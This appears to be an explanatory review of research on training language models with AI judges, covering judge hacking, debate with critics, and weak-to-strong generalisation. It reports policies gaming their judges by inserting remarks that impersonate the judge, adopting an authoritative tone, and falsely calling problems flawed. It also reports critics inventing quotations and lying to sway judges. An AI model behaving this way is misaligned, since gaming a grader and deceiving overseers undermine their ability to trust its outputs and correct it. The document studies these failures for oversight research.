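The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition with short numerical answers. The judge solved about 66% of them itself. The policy began slightly below that level and soon passed it.

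The policy reasoned in private and then wrote a solution. The judge read the solution without a reference answer and graded it eight times, and the reward was the share of favourable verdicts. Kenton and colleagues had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

On held-out problems, accuracy rose to a peak of about 72.6% and then fell, while the reward kept rising. The judge's grades were therefore useful at first, unlike in Zhou's experiment, where accuracy never improved. The judge's verdicts became steadily less correlated with the truth.

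The policy had learned to add remarks impersonating the judge to its solutions. These remarks appeared in about 90% of cases by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The policy also adopted an authoritative tone, relied on shortcuts and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge received no training, so the changes in the policy's solutions must have caused the changes in its assessments.

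Two simple changes to the judging made matters worse. The policy learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one. When the policy had to write short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell more quickly.

### Adding a critic

Kenton and colleagues then tried debate, a method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. In this version, the policy plays both a solver, which writes a solution, and a critic, which argues that the solution is wrong. The judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is correct. If the solver's reward is r, the critic's is 1 − r. After training, the developer discards the critic and keeps only the solver's first answer.

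The hope is that a judge can confirm an error it could not have found. For the flawed inequality proof described earlier, a critic could supply the counterexample, and the judge would only have to check the arithmetic.

Training debaters had a poor record before this. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first clear gain in a judge's accuracy, on reading-comprehension questions with two possible answers. Kenton and colleagues instead measured whether the solver itself improved:

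| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.63% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.74% |
| Known answers | 77.30% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by using a judge instead of known answers:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

This percentage is less precise than it looks, because the result for known answers comes from a single run. If the true peak were 75.85%, the lower end of that run's interval, the critic would have recovered 66%.

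Kenton and colleagues care more about what happened after the peak. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling, so a developer without known answers would lose less accuracy by training for too long. Some of this stability may come from slower learning, since the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch trained the solver. Slower learning does not easily explain the higher peak, however.

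### How the critic misleads the judge

The critic also learns to exploit the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, the judge favoured longer critiques, so the critic wrote much longer ones and won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues report in their summary of the work that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they can also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

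Within these limits, the critic often pointed out steps that the solver had skipped. It also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely did. Kenton and colleagues accept that the critic may lie, since its only purpose is to put pressure on the solver. Accepting this is reasonable only if false objections persuade the judge less often than true ones.

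They contrast their results with an experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections but the solver's accuracy still rose. This is possible because training depends on the difference between how often the judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. A judge that accepts only 20% of right answers but 5% of wrong ones still rewards right answers more often, though its grades would be nearly useless for measuring accuracy. Wells and colleagues also used a smaller policy that could already solve most of the problems, and they limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. The experiments differ in so many ways that it is unclear why hacking fell in one and grew in the other.

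Kenton and colleagues also weakened their judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. The policy then exploited the judge sooner, and a single critique did less to prevent this. The critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. A rebuttal from the solver had made no difference with the normal judge, but here it brought accuracy close to the normal judge's level with one critique. The rebuttals were full of capital letters and accusations, so the extra round improved the judge's verdicts without making the debaters more honest.

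### Debate without training

A critic can also help a judge grade answers from a model that is not in training. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge on 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. They compared debate with a set-up in which the solver defended its answer and no critic replied. The percentages in this table are the shares of problems that each model solved by itself:

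| Task | Debater | Judge | Change in judge's macro F1, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, 73.7% | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, 67.7% | gpt-oss-20B, 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | Qwen3-4B, 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 62.5% | Gemini 3 Flash, 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, 60.5% | Claude Opus 4.5, 28.8% | +15.7 |

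In the three pairs that improved, the false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of right answers rejected hardly changed. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them.

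The two judges that solved the fewest problems were among those that gained most, which is encouraging for using judges on problems they cannot solve. But the pairs that improved also contained the most capable models. With only five pairs, it is hard to tell whether the critic's advantage or the models' general ability mattered more.

It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. On 28 difficult questions, Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used best-of-N selection to imitate the effect of training. On the programming questions, choosing the solutions the judge liked best raised the judge's acceptance rate but lowered accuracy. Adding an untrained critic reversed the loss, and selecting the most effective critiques added no measurable benefit. In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, however, a fixed critic did no better than the judge alone. The results may differ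 because best-of-N selection only chooses among solutions the policy already writes, while over a long training run the policy can learn to get around a fixed critic.

### Whether the gap or the judge matters more

Kenton and colleagues say that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) likewise treats supervision as a contest whose result depends on both sides' abilities, which it measures with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. At a gap of 400 points, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate and between 9% and 14% for three other kinds of supervision.

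Wang tested the alternative, that the judge's own skill matters more than its lead over the policy. If the lead matters, a judge becomes less safe as the policy improves, so one that is safe for one policy may be unsafe for its successor. If only the judge's skill matters, a developer could test a judge once and keep using it.

The two explanations are hard to separate. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, its skill and its lead over the policy both fell. Wang measured the lead as

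lead = logit(judge's AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy)

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). For any one policy, the last term is constant, so a more skilful judge always has a larger lead. Only a comparison between policies can separate the two, and Wang had just two policies.

Training both policies against the same judge gave conflicting results on which one raised the judge's false positive rate faster. The larger policy took about 90 steps to push the 7B judge's rate halfway from its starting level to 100%, and the smaller one took an estimated 190. But the larger policy took 45 steps to push it 30% of the way, and the smaller one took 49. With the 3B judge, the larger policy took slightly longer to reach the 30% mark, at 23 steps compared with 17.

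Wang also cites a creative-writing experiment by Raychev and colleagues in which the judge's size mattered most, even when the judge was much larger than the model being trained.

The two explanations may be partly compatible, because a judge's skill depends on which model's answers it grades. All four judges that Wang paired with both policies had a lower AUC on the larger policy's answers. The 1.5B judge, for example, scored 0.740 on the smaller policy's answers and 0.677 on the larger one's. Zhou and colleagues had also found that judges accept more wrong answers from stronger models. So far, there is better evidence that the judge's skill matters than that its lead over the policy does, but a developer still has to measure that skill again for each new policy.

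### Rejecting right answers or rewarding plausible ones

A judge without a reference answer faces a dilemma when the policy can solve problems the judge cannot. Suppose the judge can solve 40 of 100 problems, and the policy solves 36 of those 40 and 34 of the other 60, for a total of 70.

A strict judge accepts only answers that match its own, so it rejects all 34 right answers to the problems it gets wrong. Suppose it also accepts 3 wrong answers because it has made the same mistakes. A deferential judge accepts any answer in which it finds no error. Suppose it finds every error on the 40 problems it can solve and none on the other 60.

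| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Policy's reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 36 of 70 | 3 of 30 | 39% |
| Deferential judge | 70 of 70 | 26 of 30 | 96% |

The policy's true score is 70%, but the strict judge makes it look about as weak as the judge itself, and the deferential judge makes it look almost perfect.

A strict judge can harm training as well as measurement. Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a problem that the judge gets wrong. Six are right, and one of the two wrong answers matches the judge's. The judge rewards only that one, so training makes the six right answers less likely and teaches the policy the judge's mistake.

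The policy has a better chance of becoming more accurate than its judge if the judge solves the problem afresh each time it grades. The average reward for an answer is then the probability that the judge would give it, so training pushes the policy towards the judge's most common answer. If the judge is right 30% of the time and gives each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time, the policy can learn the right answer even though the judge is usually wrong. But if the judge gives one wrong answer 50% of the time, the policy will learn that answer instead. A policy that maximises this reward can therefore be only as accurate as the judge's most common answers.

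The deferential judge avoids punishing right answers, but it gives right and wrong answers the same reward on the 60 problems it cannot solve, so the model at first has nothing to learn from on those problems. If a real judge is slightly more likely to accept answers with a confident tone or a certain layout, training on those problems will reward only that tone or layout.

A compromise between the two judges reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The judge could instead withhold its grade whenever its own attempts at a problem disagree. This would avoid many bad rewards, but the policy would learn nothing from those problems, and the judge would still grade the problems it consistently gets wrong.

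In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, most of the judges that benefited from debate had been too ready to accept answers, but Claude Opus 4.5 had been too ready to reject them, and the critic mainly led it to accept more right answers. A critic can therefore help both kinds of judge, provided the judge can check the critic's claims.

That condition is difficult to meet. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic using known answers while keeping the solver fixed. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones fairly well when they rewarded it for its own verdict, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the right verdict. They suspect that the judge was too hard to sway or its verdicts too noisy.

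Part of the difficulty may come from grading final answers. A solution with a flawed step can still end in the right number, so a judge that agrees with the critic that a step is wrong may have to solve the problem itself to know whether the answer is right.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

The policy might still surpass its judge by learning from the 40 problems that the judge grades well and applying what it learns to the other 60. OpenAI tested a simpler version of this idea in 2023, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. A weak model labelled examples, and a stronger model trained on the labels, including the wrong ones. The strong models consistently did better than their supervisors. GPT-4, trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model with a method that gave weight to its own confident predictions, came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 generalised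 correctly even to hard problems that the small model had failed.

A likely explanation is that GPT-4 already had the relevant knowledge and mainly learned from the labels which task to perform. A student model outperforms its supervisor only where it does not copy the supervisor's mistakes. Even so, GPT-4 still performed far below its full ability, and the paper warned that training on human feedback might scale poorly to models more capable than people.

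Training on a judge's grades is a harder case. In the OpenAI experiment, the supervisor labelled a fixed set of examples, so the student could not influence which mistakes the supervisor made. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes the answers that the judge grades, and it gets a higher reward whenever it finds one that the judge wrongly accepts.

Progress since then has been uneven. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues compared methods for training a strong model with a weak supervisor. They scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on true labels. Two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods on the task of predicting which chat replies people prefer, and the best closed 23% of the gap. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then found methods that closed up to 97% in five days, for about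 $18,000. The agents could check their results against the true labels as often as they liked, which someone with only a weak supervisor could not do. The best method also worked on mathematics and code, but when the researchers tried another of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, it gained only half a point, which could be chance.

A weak model may be more useful as a critic than as a judge. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model that solved 40% of 60 AIME problems commented on the answers of a model that solved 71.7%. The stronger model then revised its answers and solved 75.0%, a gain of only two problems. The researchers did not test how much it would have gained by revising without comments.

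Their results on a test of following instructions suggest that revision alone may explain much of the benefit. Over 16 attempts, the strong model got at least one answer right on 77.8% of the prompts by itself and 90.8% with the weak model's comments. With the worst comments the researchers could select, the figure was still 88.0%.

Jin and colleagues also trained strong models on the effect of these comments. Average accuracy on 121 science questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the last round. They kept only comments that led to a correct answer, so someone had to know the answers.

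Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, used a trained 4B model to guide the training of an 8B one. The larger model needed 33% to 67% fewer updates than under GRPO to reach its teacher's level, which it then surpassed. Here too, the reward came from a mechanical check, and the weak model only helped determine how strongly each update pushed in directions the check already supported. Both experiments are good evidence that a weaker model can help train a stronger one, but neither relied on the weaker model to decide which answers were right.

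### Being correct and being accepted

A policy that gives correct answers and one that gives answers the judge will accept look the same on problems the judge can solve. The strict judge that solves 40 of 100 problems would accept only 40 answers from a policy that solved all 100. It would accept all 100 answers from a policy that always reproduced its own, though only 40 would be right. The reward therefore differs only on the 60 problems the judge cannot solve, where it favours the less accurate policy.

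The deferential judge would give the same grades to a policy that solved all 100 problems and to one that solved the easy 40 and wrote convincing nonsense for the rest, because it would accept every answer from both.

Wang and colleagues express the problem as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Judge hacking occurs when training raises the part of a judge's score that comes from its biases. A developer who sees only the total score can't tell whether a rise reflects better answers, answers that better suit those biases, or both.

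Learning to get the judge to accept answers may also be easier than learning to solve the problems. Kenton and colleagues compared how well the rewards from training problems carried over to new ones. When known answers determined the reward, the policy did much better on the training problems than on new ones. When the judge determined it, this gap was much smaller, and the contrast between the two methods grew when they used only a fifth of the training problems. They suggest that a weakness in the judge can be exploited on almost any problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. A high score from the judge on new problems is therefore weak evidence that the policy can solve them, because its ability to persuade may be what carried over.

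Instructions did not reliably control what the policy learned either. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers. At first it did, sometimes adding remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". As training continued, it began solving the problems correctly despite the instruction, because right answers received more reward. The reward overrode a bad instruction here, but it also overrode the critic's instruction to confirm correct solutions.

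Kenton and colleagues suspect that a model trained for long enough will learn to exploit any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something counteracts this. They also worry that a model rewarded for getting around its grader could become more likely to break rules elsewhere. Their experiments covered only mathematics, so they provide no evidence for this wider effect.

We can find out which of the two a policy has learned by testing it on problems that the judge gets wrong but whose answers are known. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2025), which Jin and colleagues cite, found that strong models behaved as intended on questions that their weak supervisor understood but not on the rest.

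An average over all problems can hide this split. Suppose training raises the policy's accuracy from 90% to 100% on the 40 problems that the judge can solve and lowers it from 57% to 50% on the other 60. Overall accuracy stays at about 70%, although the policy has become worse on the problems where it was ahead of its judge. Detecting this requires experts who can answer questions that the judge cannot, and there are fewer such questions as judges improve.
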